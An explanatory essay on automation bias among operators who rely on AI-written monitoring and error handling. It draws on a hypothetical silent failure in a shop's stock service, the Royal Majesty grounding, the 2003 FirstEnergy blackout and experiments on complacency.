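# Automation bias in engineering teams: how operators come to trust AI-built monitoring and error handling they cannot inspect

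## What AI-built monitoring is and what it means to rely on it

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system's output, or its lack of output, instead of looking for evidence oneself. Researchers have documented it in aviation and medical diagnosis. Software teams are exposed to it through monitoring, the programs that collect measurements from a running system and call a person when something breaks. AI systems now write part of that monitoring, and in some teams an AI model also reads the measurements and evaluates the alerts. Operators depend on the result. An operator is anyone responsible for keeping a running system healthy, including the software engineer on call at night.

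Suppose an online shop has a small program, the stock service, that reads from a database how many units of each product remain. A coding agent (an AI system that plans, writes, runs and revises code with little step-by-step direction) wrote the service, its error handling and its health check. At 02:10, a firewall change cuts the service off from the database. The shop stays online, the health check keeps reporting "healthy", and the engineer on call sleeps. At 08:00, a customer complains that the shop sold her a lamp it did not have. The engineer opens the status page, sees "healthy", assumes the warehouse made a mistake and does not investigate further.

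### From the failed request to the engineer's phone

The agent's code might look like this, in the programming language Python:

```python
def stock_level(item):
    for attempt in range(3):
        try:
            return database.read(item, timeout=0.2)
        except Exception:
            pass
    return last_known[item]

def health():
    return "healthy"
```

A customer opens the page for the lamp, and the shop runs `stock_level`, but the database doesn't reply. A timeout, which limits how long a program waits for a reply, ends the attempt after 0.2 seconds. Without a timeout, waiting requests can hold memory and connections until the server runs out, according to *Timeouts, retries, and backoff with jitter*, a guide from Amazon's cloud-computing business, AWS.

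The expired timeout raises an exception, which OpenMV's programming manual *Handling errors* defines as a structured way to report that something went wrong. Python stops the current call and searches the surrounding code for a handler. Here the handler is the `except` line, whose only instruction is `pass`, meaning "do nothing". Real Python's *An Introduction to Python Exceptions* warns that this combination lets a program continue silently. Programmers call the result a swallowed exception, an error that is reported to neither the rest of the program nor the operator.

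The error handler then retries a failed request up to twice. Many network faults last only a moment, so retrying is sound engineering, but it also hides failures. If each attempt fails independently one time in ten, all three fail one time in a thousand. A dashboard that counts only final results will show 99.9 per cent success while a tenth of the attempts are failing. Amazon's teams measure retries separately, with their own alarm, according to AWS's *Avoiding fallback in distributed systems*.

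After the third failure, the function returns the last stock figure it read before 02:10. This is a fallback, a substitute value or mode used when the normal one is unavailable. The page loads with a plausible number, and the web server records a success.

For a person to hear of the problem, the program has to leave some sign of it. Logs are text records of events, metrics are numbers measured over time (such as errors per minute), and traces follow one request through several services. Observability is how well people can use these to tell what is happening inside a system. An alert rule sends a message when a metric crosses a threshold, and a message urgent enough to ring someone's phone is called a page. The stock service's handler writes no log line and the error count stays at zero, so a rule that pages someone when one per cent of requests fail never fires. The only sign of the problem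 is that each request now takes 0.6 seconds longer. Google's *Monitoring Distributed Systems*, a chapter of its handbook on running large services, also counts a "success" response with the wrong content as an error, but adds that only end-to-end tests can detect it. The stock service has a silent failure, meaning that it keeps running and gives no signal that anything is wrong.

A health check is a small test that another program runs at intervals, for example to decide whether to keep sending customers to this copy of the service. AWS's *Choosing the right health check with Elastic Load Balancing* divides these tests into liveness checks (does the machine respond at all?), local or "shallow" checks of the one copy, and dependency or "deep" checks, which also test the things the copy needs, such as its database. The `health` function above tests nothing and returns "healthy" as long as the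 program can answer. Crawford (2023), in *How to Build and Manage a Resilient Service Using Health Checks*, demonstrated the same fault by pointing a web service at a database table that did not exist. Every recommendation request failed, but every copy of the service still reported healthy. She then added a fallback, a fixed recommendation for a colouring book, which hid the failures from customers too. Later she broke one copy's credentials and switched on deep checks, which identified the broken copy.

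A shallow check can be a deliberate choice. Crawford advises against using deep checks to decide which machines to replace, because one broken database could then cause the automatic termination of every copy at once. Smithery's *Health Checks*, an instruction file for coding agents, prescribes a liveness check that returns OK immediately without testing any dependencies, and a separate readiness check that does test them. The word "healthy" correctly indicated that the program was running, but the engineer took it to mean that the database was working.

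With a heartbeat, the service sends a signal at regular intervals, and an alert is raised if the signal stops. The stock service's heartbeat would have stopped at 02:10 if the service had sent it after each successful database read, but it would have continued all night if a timer had sent it whether or not the reads succeeded.

### What the AI built

"AI-built monitoring" can mean error handling that an AI wrote, as in `stock_level`. Error handling determines whether a failure leaves any evidence. If it discards an exception without recording it, nothing later in the system can recover it.

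AI-built monitoring can also mean checks and alert rules that an AI wrote. Such a rule may miss a failure even when the evidence exists, because every threshold trades missed failures against false alarms. A check that runs every minute and wrongly fails one time in a thousand produces about 43 false pages a month, so if real failures come once a month, only about one page in 44 is real. Parasuraman and Riley, in a 1997 review of how people use automation, observed that designers often set this trade-off without considering how rare the condition is, and that false alarms commonly lead people to neglect the system. A looser threshold reduces false pages but leaves more failures unreported, whether a human or an AI wrote the rule. A check may also leave out important tests by default. The basic example in Microsoft's *Health checks* sets up a health endpoint that tests no dependencies, and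 a developer or a coding agent has to add those tests. Vendors have begun to package their advice for agents. AWS, for example, offers reusable "skills" for AI coding assistants alongside its guidance on retries, timeouts and graceful degradation.

An AI model may also watch the system itself, or judge which alerts need a person's attention. A coding agent finishes its work before the service runs and leaves ordinary code that a team can read and test, whereas a model that judges alerts makes a fresh decision each time, and its verdict on one alert is weak evidence about its verdict on the next. Google's 2016 handbook reports that the company's engineers avoided an earlier version of this, "magic" systems that try to learn thresholds or detect causes automatically. They wanted the whole path from a fault to a page to be simple enough for everyone on the team to understand.

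A team may have all of these at once, and their weaknesses add up. A model that reviews alerts would not have helped the stock service, because there was no alert to review.

### Why operators cannot inspect it

Often the code is readable, but there is too much of it. A bare `pass` that is easy to catch in ten lines of code is hard to catch in a change of four thousand. Thoughtworks' *Complacency with AI-generated code* (2024), an entry in the software consultancy's regular survey of technologies, warned that developers become less vigilant after a few good experiences with an assistant. Its 2025 update added that developers find it harder to review agents' work as the sets of changes get larger. These are practitioners' judgements rather than measurements, but it is clear enough why review gets harder when there is more code to read and no more time to read it.

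More reading time does not help when the reader lacks the context. AWS's article on fallback describes an outage at Amazon from around 2001. The website showed shipping speeds, which it fetched from a cache, a fast temporary store. If the cache was unhealthy, the code queried the database directly. The logic fits in five lines and is easy to follow, but those lines did not show that the caches might all fail at about the same time, or that the database could not carry the whole site's traffic. After some months of normal running, the caches failed together, the database locked up, and both the website and Amazon's fulfilment centres stopped. The article adds that by the time such a rarely used path runs, the engineers who wrote it have probably forgotten how it worked. If an agent wrote the code, the team may never have had an engineer who knew how it worked.

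A learned model presents a different obstacle because its decision is not written down as a rule. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) states that researchers often cannot trace how a particular input leads to a particular output. A model's behaviour depends on billions or trillions of numerical parameters, and it represents information across many of them at once. Techniques for explaining a model's inner workings rely on major simplifying assumptions and can mislead. An operator who wants to know why a model dismissed an alert cannot find out by reading the model's parameters, but can test it on similar alerts and compare the verdicts.

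### Trust, bias and reasonable delegation

When full inspection is impractical, people fall back on trust. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that a person or machine will help someone reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose. Reliance is behaviour, and it doesn't always match trust because workload and time pressure also affect what people do. An engineer with four other incidents open may act on a "healthy" status while doubting it.

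Trust is calibrated when it matches how reliable the system is in the situation at hand. Lee and See call any excess overtrust and any shortfall distrust. They also distinguish trust in a particular function from trust in the whole system. In the stock service, the health check may have been right every time a program crashed over two hundred nights, so the engineer's trust in it as a crash detector is well founded. But the check never tested the database connection, so extending that trust to the connection is overtrust, and the check's good record makes this mistake easy.

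An omission error is a failure to act on a problem because the automation did not report it. The engineer makes this error when no alert comes and the shop keeps selling lamps it does not have. A commission error means acting on wrong automated advice despite evidence against it. It would occur if an AI model blamed the complaint on a late delivery file from the warehouse and the engineer reran the file, even though no stock figure in the service had changed since 02:10.

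Automation complacency means checking an automated system less often than its real failure rate and the stakes warrant, and missing failures as a result. An operator who relies on the word "healthy" to settle one customer's complaint is showing automation bias. Going half a year without comparing the shop's figures with the database may be complacency, but judging that requires a standard for how much checking is enough.

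A simple model gives the best interval between manual checks. Suppose a check, such as a test order, costs *c* dollars, silent failures arrive at a rate of λ per hour, and each failure costs *L* dollars for every hour it goes unnoticed. Someone who checks every *T* hours spends *c*/*T* dollars per hour on checking. On average, a failure starts halfway between two checks and goes unnoticed for *T*/2 hours, so failures add λ*LT*/2 dollars per hour. The total is lowest when *T* = √(2*c*/(λ*L*)). With a $5 check, one silent failure per 1,000 hours and losses of $1,000 an hour, the best interval is a little over three hours. If failures become a hundred times rarer, the interval grows only tenfold, to about 32 hours.

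In this model, better automation therefore justifies less checking, but some is always needed. An engineer who keeps to that interval and is still caught out by a failure has delegated reasonably and had bad luck. The standard depends on the task. For a flight simulation with one automated task, *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* found that the best checking strategy was the same regardless of how reliable the automation was. The shop's practical problem is that nobody knows λ, because silent failures go uncounted.

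Automation bias differs from ordinary carelessness. One way to tell them apart is to imagine that there was no status page. If the engineer would then have queried the database, relying on the word "healthy" instead was automation bias. If the complaint would have sat unread anyway, the automation had little to do with it. The operator isn't always at fault, either. Parasuraman and Riley call overreliance on automation "misuse" and neglect of it "disuse", and they use "abuse" for when designers and managers automate a function without due regard for the effect on human performance. A manager who has agents write all the error handling and leaves no time for reviewing it fits that description.

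### The current assessment of automation bias with AI

Bengio and colleagues define automation bias slightly more narrowly, as relying too much on automated outputs while discounting information that contradicts them. They find evidence of it in AI-assisted decisions, including medical diagnosis, and report that this evidence has grown since January 2025. The size and persistence of the bias seem to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the outcome.

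The report's main example is a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people did an annotation task with suggestions labelled as coming from an AI. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when the correction took extra effort, or when they held more favourable attitudes toward AI. The effort finding applies most readily to the stock service, where accepting "healthy" takes a glance but checking it means logging in, finding the right table and comparing figures by hand. Loss of skill may matter too. The report cites a clinical study in which doctors' ability to detect tumours without AI had dropped by about 6 per cent three months after AI support was introduced.

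The assessment also lists large gaps, including little access to data on how people use AI systems in practice and few studies that follow users over time. There is a further gap for on-call engineers. In annotation and AI-assisted diagnosis, a person accepts or corrects the AI's suggestion, but an engineer who receives no alert has no suggestion to judge. For cases where people overlook what a system fails to flag, Bengio and colleagues cite research on aviation and task monitoring that used automation without AI.

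## Two accidents in which monitoring failed silently

In two accidents, older kinds of automated monitoring failed without alerting the operators. In 1995 a cruise ship ran aground after steering by estimated positions for about 33 hours. In 2003 an electricity company in Ohio lost three major power lines while its alarm software was stalled, and the blackout that followed hit an area with about 50 million people. Neither accident involved AI, but both are useful here because investigators reconstructed the full sequence of events, including what the operators did, from instrument logs, recorded phone calls and the testimony of the people on duty. We can't estimate from these two cases how often monitoring fails in this way, because hardly anyone investigates a silent failure that does no harm.

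### How the Royal Majesty went off course

The *Royal Majesty* left St George's, Bermuda, for Boston at noon on 9 June 1995 with 1,509 people aboard. Its autopilot followed a programmed track and corrected for wind and current, so it needed a constant supply of accurate positions. These came from a GPS receiver, which used satellite signals. A Loran-C receiver, which used signals from radio stations on land, served as a backup. Before departure the navigator tested the equipment and found nothing wrong. At about 12:30 he compared the positions from the two receivers, and they agreed to within about a mile.

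The Royal Majesty first lost its GPS signal at 12:52, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) accident report, *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997). The signal returned briefly at 13:09 and was gone for good by 13:12. The antenna cable was separating from its connector. It ran unprotected across the roof of the bridge, where people could trip over it, and someone had painted over it at least twice. The investigators never established what had pulled it loose.

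The receiver then fell back to dead reckoning, which estimates a position from the last known one using the ship's speed and heading. Dead reckoning does not account for drift caused by wind or current, and an east-north-easterly wind blew for most of the voyage. The ship drifted at an average of only about half a knot, but by the next evening it was 17 nautical miles west of its track.

### Why no alarm sounded

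The receiver signaled the change with a series of chirps lasting one second in total, and it displayed "SOL" (no valid satellite solution) and "DR" (dead reckoning) on a screen about three inches high. It also closed a switch that could have set off a loud external alarm, but the installer had not connected one. The receiver was in the chart room behind the main console, too far away for the officer on watch to hear the chirps or read the letters easily.

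The receiver also marked the position data it sent to the autopilot as "invalid". The autopilot's software ignored that mark and read a label identifying the type of device, which was still GPS. The autopilot's manufacturer, STN Atlas, had expected a GPS receiver without satellites to send empty fields, stop sending, or repeat the same position. Raytheon, which made the receiver, had assumed that any equipment using the data would check whether it was valid. The industry's data standard had no code for dead reckoning as an operating mode, so the two companies had handled that mode differently. The NTSB still held that STN Atlas should have programmed the autopilot to read the validity mark, because the company claimed compatibility with the standard that defined the mark.

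The one remaining safeguard was the autopilot, which calculated its own dead-reckoning position and sounded a loud alarm if this differed from the receiver's position by more than 200 metres. This check works while the receiver has satellite signals, but without them both devices calculate from the same speed log and compass. If the instruments give a velocity *v*, and wind and current add a drift *w*, after a time *t* both devices place the ship at *vt* from the starting point, while its true position is (*v* + *w*)*t*. Both calculated positions are wrong by *wt*, but the difference between them is zero, so the alarm could not sound however far the ship drifted.

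### What the officers could have checked

The officers plotted the ship's position on a paper chart every hour, as the captain required. They took the coordinates from the GPS receiver, so the chart always matched the map on the console, and both reassured the captain. Company rules required a position check at least every 30 minutes but did not specify what to check the position against.

All the watch officers testified that they had not seen "SOL" or "DR" during their watches. They knew what the letters meant and had often seen them before, when something obstructed the antenna's view of the satellites. The map would jump about, the position alarm would usually sound, and after a few minutes everything would return to normal. The NTSB suggested that this history had led the officers to wait for the alarm, meant as a backup, and stop looking at the letters, the primary indication. On this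 voyage the map didn't jump and the alarm didn't sound.

The Loran-C worked throughout, as far as the investigators could tell, and gave the correct position where the ship grounded. Near Bermuda, the navigator expected it to differ from the GPS by up to a mile. With a steady drift of half a knot, the gap between them would have exceeded a mile in about two hours. The chief officer testified that he compared the receivers at 17:00 and 18:00 on the second day and found them a mile apart. This is hard to reconcile with the ship being many miles off course by then. The investigators concluded that nobody was deliberately cross-checking the two.

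A depth alarm could also have warned the crew. They normally set it to sound when there was less than three metres of water under the keel, but it was still at zero, the setting for harbours. Set to three metres, it might have given as much as 40 minutes' warning.

At about 18:45 the chief officer saw a radar target where he expected the buoy at the entrance to the Boston shipping lanes. The target was probably a different buoy, about 15 miles from the right one, that happened to appear at the expected time. Glare from the setting sun kept him from identifying it by eye, and he later said that the GPS and the map had made confirmation seem unnecessary. He told the captain that the ship had passed the entrance buoy.

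The second officer took over at 20:00 and reduced the radar's range from 12 miles to 6. About half an hour later the lookouts reported a yellow light, and then several high red lights. The red lights were on radio towers on Nantucket, about 30 miles from the shipping lanes and not normally visible from there. He acknowledged the reports but took no action. He never saw the next buoy in the lanes but told the captain that he had. He testified that he did this because he had "checked the GPS and was on track". Shortly after 22:10 a lookout reported blue and white water straight ahead. At 22:25 the ship ran onto a shoal ten miles east of Nantucket. No one was hurt, and the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million.

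### How FirstEnergy lost its alarms

The second accident began on the afternoon of 14 August 2003 in the control room of FirstEnergy, a utility that supplied Cleveland and Akron. Its operators monitored the grid through an energy management system, software that collects and displays measurements from lines and power stations and raises an alarm when something changes or passes a limit. No one can watch thousands of measurements at once, so operators depend on the alarms to know where to look.

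FirstEnergy's last valid alarm arrived at 14:14, according to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004). The alarm software then stalled while processing an event. New data piled up behind that event, and no further alarms reached the screens or the printed log. FirstEnergy's system had no alarm for the failure of its own alarms, though it could have had one.

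The cause was a race condition, a fault that appears only when two processes use the same data at an unlucky moment. The Register (2004) reported that the supplier, GE Energy, needed about eight weeks to find it. The window for the error lasted only milliseconds, so ordinary testing was unlikely to catch it, and GE's engineers had to add delays to the program before they could reproduce the crash.

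The rest of the system kept collecting accurate data. An operator could still have seen which lines were in service by opening the right display, but only by searching through many screens by hand. The control room had no wall map of the grid that might have made a lost line stand out.

FirstEnergy's IT staff knew more than the operators about the computer failures but less about the alarms. They received automatic pages when remote terminals began failing at about 14:20, when the main server running the alarm software failed at 14:41, and when its backup failed at 14:54. The backup failed because the switchover had transferred the alarm program to it still stalled. With both servers down, the operators' screens took up to 59 seconds to refresh instead of the usual one to three. The pens on several paper charts drew flat lines at the last valid measurement, and the investigators found no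 sign that anyone noticed or reported this.

By 15:08 the IT staff had restarted the main server. The startup diagnostics, like the stock service's health check, showed only whether programs were running. Every expected process was running, so the staff believed they had fixed the problem, but the alarm software was still frozen. They had not told the operators about the server failures and did not ask them whether alarms were arriving again.

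The first of the three lines, Harding–Chamberlin, disconnected at 15:05, three minutes before that restart finished. It had touched an overgrown tree while carrying only 44 per cent of its rated load. Hanna–Juniper followed at 15:32 and Star–South Canton at 15:41, also because of trees. Each loss shifted more power onto the remaining lines.

### The calls that contradicted the screens

From 14:32 onwards, people outside the control room described a grid that didn't match what FirstEnergy's operators believed. The main calls in the Task Force's account were these:

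| Time | Caller | Report | Response at FirstEnergy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14:32 | AEP, a neighbouring utility | Star–South Canton had disconnected and reconnected at 14:27 | The operators had no record of it and did not pursue it |
| 15:19 | AEP | Equipment at its end had confirmed the event | The operator had received no alarms and saw no problem |
| About 15:35 | Two power stations and another FirstEnergy control centre | Voltage spikes and triggered fault recorders | The operators suspected local distribution or another company's grid |
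| 15:36 | MISO, the regional coordinator | Another line would overload if Hanna–Juniper failed (it already had) | No effective action |
| 15:45 | AEP | Star–South Canton was out and other lines were overloaded | The operators recognised that the line was out |
| 15:56 | PJM, the neighbouring regional coordinator | Sammis–Star was above its emergency limit | The operators could not confirm it and thought AEP had lost equipment |

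The lack of alarms at FirstEnergy also misled AEP. After the 15:19 call, AEP dismissed the readings from its own fault recorder as a "fluke", although a technician at the substation had verified them. MISO might have provided an independent view, but its software for calculating the state of the grid was effectively out of service from 12:15 to 16:04. MISO's alarms registered equipment switching off on FirstEnergy's grid, but staff had to look up which line each piece of equipment belonged to, and they missed the alarms.

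At 15:42 a FirstEnergy operator told the IT staff that "nothing seems to be updating on the computers". According to one passage of the final report, the IT staff told the operators instead. In either case, nearly an hour and a half had passed since the last alarm. The two groups discussed a full restart but decided against it because the grid already looked precarious and the operators would have lost still more of their system during the restart. A full restart early the next morning cleared the fault.

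The Sammis–Star line disconnected at 16:05:57, and failures spread across the north-eastern United States and Ontario within about seven minutes. The investigators' modelling indicated that FirstEnergy could have prevented the blackout by cutting 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron before the line disconnected. The operators had the authority to cut demand, but for most of the afternoon they didn't know they needed to.

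### A concealing fallback and a dead monitor

The displays on the *Royal Majesty* worked but showed wrong information. The receiver replaced a missing measurement with a plausible estimate, and the console presented the estimate as a satellite position. This is a concealing fallback, as is the stock service's handler returning an old stock figure as if it were current.

At FirstEnergy, the underlying information was largely correct and available, but the software that should have directed operators to it had stopped. The operators took the absence of alarms as evidence that the grid was healthy, although a stalled alarm system also produces no alarms.

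The two failures call for different checks. The ship's officers needed a source that did not share the receiver's inputs, such as the Loran-C, the depth sounder or the coastline, because the console showed a false position however often they looked at it. FirstEnergy's operators could have learned a great deal from their ordinary screens but had no reason to look. A test alarm, or a heartbeat that depended on the alarm software processing events, would have given them one.

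The two faults can also occur together. FirstEnergy's monitor was dead, and its flat-lined charts were also small concealing fallbacks, since they drew an old measurement as though it were new. They were easier to detect than the ship's estimate because demand for electricity is always changing. A dead-reckoning position moves at a believable speed, so it will pass a check that only tests whether the data are changing.

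### How far the operators were to blame

Researchers disagree about whether complacency explains accidents like these or only labels them afterwards. If complacency means checking too seldom, it is hard to apply to the ship's officers, who checked the position every hour. Their checks failed because the officers used the same source each time.

For the first day, in open ocean, I would put most of the failure down to design and procedure.

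The evidence readily available to the officers was a one-second chirp, two small labels in another room and a backup receiver that no procedure required anyone to check. The NTSB judged that a connected external alarm would have alerted them shortly after they left Bermuda. The captain and three officers, on separate watches, all missed the same labels, which also suggests that the problem was not just one inattentive person. This argument is limited because the four men shared the same informal training and habits, and their GPS had served the ship well for years. STN Atlas's manual warned that a navigator might lose interest in overseeing a system that worked faultlessly.

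The second officer bears much more of the responsibility for what happened after 20:30 on the second day. He had reports of unexpected lights, an expected buoy never appeared, and he could have tested the map by switching the radar back to 12 miles. Staying on the displayed course despite that evidence was a commission error, whereas missing the lost signal the day before was an omission error. Telling the captain that he had seen the buoy was worse than complacency, because it removed the captain's chance to investigate. The NTSB's statement of probable cause lists the officers' overreliance on automation, poor training, deficient design and procedures, and the second officer's inaction, without saying how much each contributed. The NTSB also concluded that the ship probably would not have grounded if the automation had been properly fitted to its users.

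When the alarms failed at 14:14, FirstEnergy's operators had almost no sign of it. One operator recorded the loss of alarms in his log under that time, but he may have written the entry later. The first AEP call was a subtle clue. Star–South Canton had already reconnected, so an operator who looked it up would have seen a line in normal service. But FirstEnergy had no record of an event that AEP had recorded, which pointed to a fault in the alarms. By the 15:19 call, Harding–Chamberlin had been out for 14 minutes, and a search through the screens would have found the outage. Relying on the lack of alarms at that point, despite a confirmed report from the other end of the line, fits the definition of automation bias well.

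Each operator also had less information than the table suggests. They kept separate handwritten logs, one of them worked across the hall, and they rarely told one another about the calls. The Task Force found that FirstEnergy had no procedures for keeping operators informed about whether their monitoring tools were working, or for testing those tools effectively after a repair. NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), the final report of the North American electricity industry's reliability body, rejected "the alarm processor failed" as a cause and traced the blackout to decisions and failures to act by people and organisations. FirstEnergy's history supports that view. Its alarms had failed before, and one employee told investigators that this was not unusual, yet the company left its operators to assume that no alarm meant no problem.

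## Experiments on people who supervise reliable automation

The officers of the *Royal Majesty* had sailed for years with a GPS receiver that worked, and their voyage can't show whether they would have watched a less reliable one more closely. Researchers can study this kind of question in a laboratory by giving people an automated monitor that sometimes fails, varying how often it fails or how much other work people have, and counting the failures they catch.

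### Three tasks at once

Much of this work goes back to two experiments in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993). The 40 participants used a simple flight simulation on a personal computer. In the main experiment, they simultaneously steered with a joystick, pumped fuel between tanks and supervised four engine gauges, in four 30-minute sessions. When a gauge's needle moved out of its normal range, software usually corrected the fault. When it missed one, the participant had ten seconds to notice and step in.

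Each ten-minute block contained 16 faults. The software caught 14 per block for some participants, caught 9 per block for others, and alternated between those two levels for the rest. Participants whose software stayed at a constant level detected 33 per cent of the faults it missed, compared with 82 per cent for those whose software alternated. The gap appeared after about 20 minutes. When watching the gauges was their only task, participants detected nearly all the faults the software missed, whether or not its reliability was constant.

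Participants could therefore see the faults and knew what to do about them. They missed the faults when two other tasks needed their hands and eyes and the software behaved the same way throughout.

The effect was large enough to offset a real difference in software quality. The alternating software missed 28 per cent of faults on average, and people caught 82 per cent of those, leaving about 5 per cent of all faults undetected. The better constant software missed only 12.5 per cent, but if people caught a third of those, about 8 per cent of all faults went undetected. The 8 per cent is a rough estimate, because the one-third catch rate is an average over the two constant groups. These results do not justify using bad software, since the same calculation gives 29 per cent undetected for the worse constant software.

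Two to seven misses every ten minutes is a high rate. In *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure* (Molloy and Parasuraman, 1996), the automation failed only once in a 30-minute session. Only about half of the people doing all three tasks noticed. They were more likely to notice the failure if it came in the first ten minutes than in the last ten, while people who only watched the gauges did equally well early and late.

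### A replication that recorded where people looked

The 1993 experiment measured what people caught, but the researchers observed only informally where participants looked. Nasrine Bagheri and Greg Jamieson of the University of Toronto repeated it in 2004 with an eye tracker that recorded each person's gaze 30 times a second. They divided 24 participants into four groups of six. The automation's reliability was constantly high for one group and constantly low for another. It alternated for the other two, starting high for one and low for the other.

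The main result held for people using software with constant high reliability, who again caught the fewest failures. This might be because failures were rarer for them, since people tend to miss rare signals. Bagheri and Jamieson tested this by looking only at the blocks in which the alternating software was also at its high level, so that everyone faced the same number of failures. The alternating groups still caught more of them.

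The constant low group, whose software missed 7 faults in 16, performed differently in Toronto than in 1993. In 1993 it was about as poor at catching the missed faults as the group whose software missed only 2. In Toronto it did about as well as the alternating groups. Bagheri and Jamieson suspected some difference in procedure, because the published description of the original experiment left out details. There is therefore more evidence that steady, good automation impairs detection than that steady automation of any quality does.

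The eye tracker showed that the constant high group left longer gaps between looks at the gauges. The gaps grew over the first three blocks and then shrank towards those of the other groups. Bagheri and Jamieson argued that this counts against complacency, since people who are becoming complacent should look less and less often. The evidence is weak, though, because each group had only six people and the test of whether the groups changed differently over time found no significant difference.

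Average trust did not differ significantly between the groups, but the test had only about a 30 per cent chance of detecting a difference of the expected size. Among all participants, those who trusted the automation more looked at the gauges less often and caught fewer failures. These correlations were moderate, and they do not show whether trust led people to look less often or whether people who looked less often saw fewer failures and so kept trusting the automation.

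### An experiment that found no complacency

Four years before the flight experiments, Thackray and Touchstone (1989), in *A Comparison of Detection Efficiency on an Air Traffic Control Monitoring Task*, looked for the same effect and did not find it. Forty students spent two hours watching a simulated radar screen that showed 16 aircraft on two flight paths, each aircraft labeled with its altitude and speed. The students had to spot conflicts, defined as two aircraft at the same altitude on the same path, which meant comparing numbers continually. Half of them had a computer aid that announced conflicts but missed two, one about midway through the first half-hour and one near the end of the session.

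The aided students caught 35 of the 40 conflicts that the aid missed (two for each of 20 students), and the unaided students caught 36 of the same 40. The researchers had expected the aided students to search less and miss more. The aided students were slower on the first miss, averaging 28 seconds against 14, but on the second the difference was small and not significant. The researchers had predicted the opposite, that the damage would grow as the session went on.

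With only 40 observations on each side, a true gap of about 15 percentage points could have gone undetected, but not one as large as the 49 points found in 1993.

Thackray and Touchstone suggested motivation as the reason. They had told the aided students that backing up the computer was an important part of the job, and students in their laboratory tended to take the role of controller seriously. The task may also have helped. All the students also had to look for three Xs in place of an altitude. The aid gave no help with this, so they had to keep scanning the same blocks of text in which the conflicts appeared. They had 90 seconds to catch each event, compared with ten for the flight participants. They also had no steering or pumping to do, so the result fits the 1993 finding that people supervise automation well when little else competes for their attention.

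When the aid worked, students who had it located an announced pair in under seven seconds. Students without it took about 20 seconds in the first hour and 30 in the second, as they tired.

### Missed events and wrong advice

In *Detecting Automation Failures in a Simulated Supervisory Control Environment*, Foroughi, Sibley and colleagues (2019) had 96 people monitor several automated displays that were 70, 85 or 95 per cent reliable. Participants failed to detect the automation's misses about two and a half times as often as its false alarms, which at least give a person something to look at. They also did worse when their workload was high.

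Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, had 80 students use a basic flight simulator. Half had an automated aid that monitored the aircraft's systems and recommended actions. The researchers told those students that the aid was very reliable but not perfect, and that the instruments were always right. When the aid failed to report an event, those students missed it about 41 per cent of the time (an omission error), while students with only the instruments missed about 3 per cent. When the aid recommended something that the instruments contradicted, students followed it about 65 per cent of the time (a commission error).

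Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) treated the gap as a warning about the design of modern cockpits. Whether such an aid does harm overall depends on how often it fails. Suppose it reports a share *r* of events, and people act on every report and catch 59 per cent of the rest. Together they catch *r* + 0.59(1 − *r*). For this to exceed the 97 per cent that unaided students caught, *r* must be above about 93 per cent. An aid that reports nine events in ten would therefore leave these people catching fewer events than they would without it. The break-even point would be lower in jobs where people without help miss a lot, which probably includes most jobs where someone installs a monitor.

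Professional pilots made the same errors. In a 1998 experiment, Mosier, Skitka and Heers had pilots of computerised aircraft fly simulated routes with similar automation failures, and the pilots missed about 55 per cent of the events that the automation failed to report. In one scenario, a message falsely indicated an engine fire while the other instruments read normally, and the pilots shut the engine down. When they described their decisions afterwards, pilots tended to remember supporting signs that had not been there.

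That last finding matters for anyone who reconstructs an incident by interviewing the people involved. The chief officer of the *Royal Majesty* testified that the positions from his two receivers had been a mile apart when the ship was already far off course, and he may have sincerely remembered a check with the usual result. A record of which screens an engineer opened is better evidence than the engineer's memory of having checked.

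The researchers also tried to make some pilots feel more accountable for their performance, but this had no significant effect. Still, pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked more and made fewer errors. The researchers found this pattern only after the fact, and it may just mean that careful pilots both feel accountable and check their instruments.

In 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested whether a second person reduces these errors by comparing crews of two with people working alone. The crews were just as likely to overlook events that the automation did not report, and just as likely to follow its wrong instructions. The two members' errors were evidently not independent, since two people who each independently missed 40 per cent of events would both miss only 16 per cent. Both members had the same aid, and each may have left the checking to the other. A second engineer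 who joins an incident call and reads the same status page is in much the same position.

### How attention could explain both kinds of error

For years, researchers studied complacency and automation bias separately. In complacency experiments, participants monitored an automated process, while in automation bias experiments they received advice to accept or reject. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed both literatures in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* and argued that the two phenomena overlap, with attention central to both.

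In their explanation, a person has several tasks and cannot attend to all of them at once. One task is automated and going well, so the person shifts attention to the others, which would go worse if neglected. How much attention shifts depends on the person, the workload and the automation's record. Usually nothing bad follows, because the automation is usually right. Each period without trouble makes the shift seem sensible and encourages more of it, a process psychologists call learned carelessness. When the automation does fail, the person has not taken in the information that would have revealed the failure. The result is an omission error if the automation gave no signal, and a commission error if it gave wrong advice. Noticing a failure draws the person's attention back to the automated task for a while.

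The account fits the experiments fairly well. When people had only the gauges to watch, nothing else competed for their attention. When the automation's reliability alternated, the quiet periods kept being interrupted. Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency in experts and novices alike, and simple practice did not remove it. The account also explains why expertise gives so little protection, since a pilot with 10,000 hours has mostly practised flying with automation that worked.

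Operators can also miss information without looking away. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, used a simulated life-support system for a space capsule, where the task was quite close to incident response. When something broke, an alarm came on, an aid proposed a diagnosis, and the participant sent a repair order. The readings needed to verify the diagnosis were hidden until the participant clicked on them, and each stayed visible for ten seconds. For most faults, two to four readings were enough. The researchers recorded every click, so they knew which readings each participant had checked.

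In earlier studies with the same kind of task, between 21 and 75 per cent of participants accepted a wrong diagnosis. Most of them had not opened all the readings they needed, but a minority had opened every one and still sent the wrong repair order. Manzey and colleagues concluded that commission errors can arise in three ways. People may stop checking before they have enough information, see the contradiction but decide that the aid is right, or look at the contradictory reading without taking it in.

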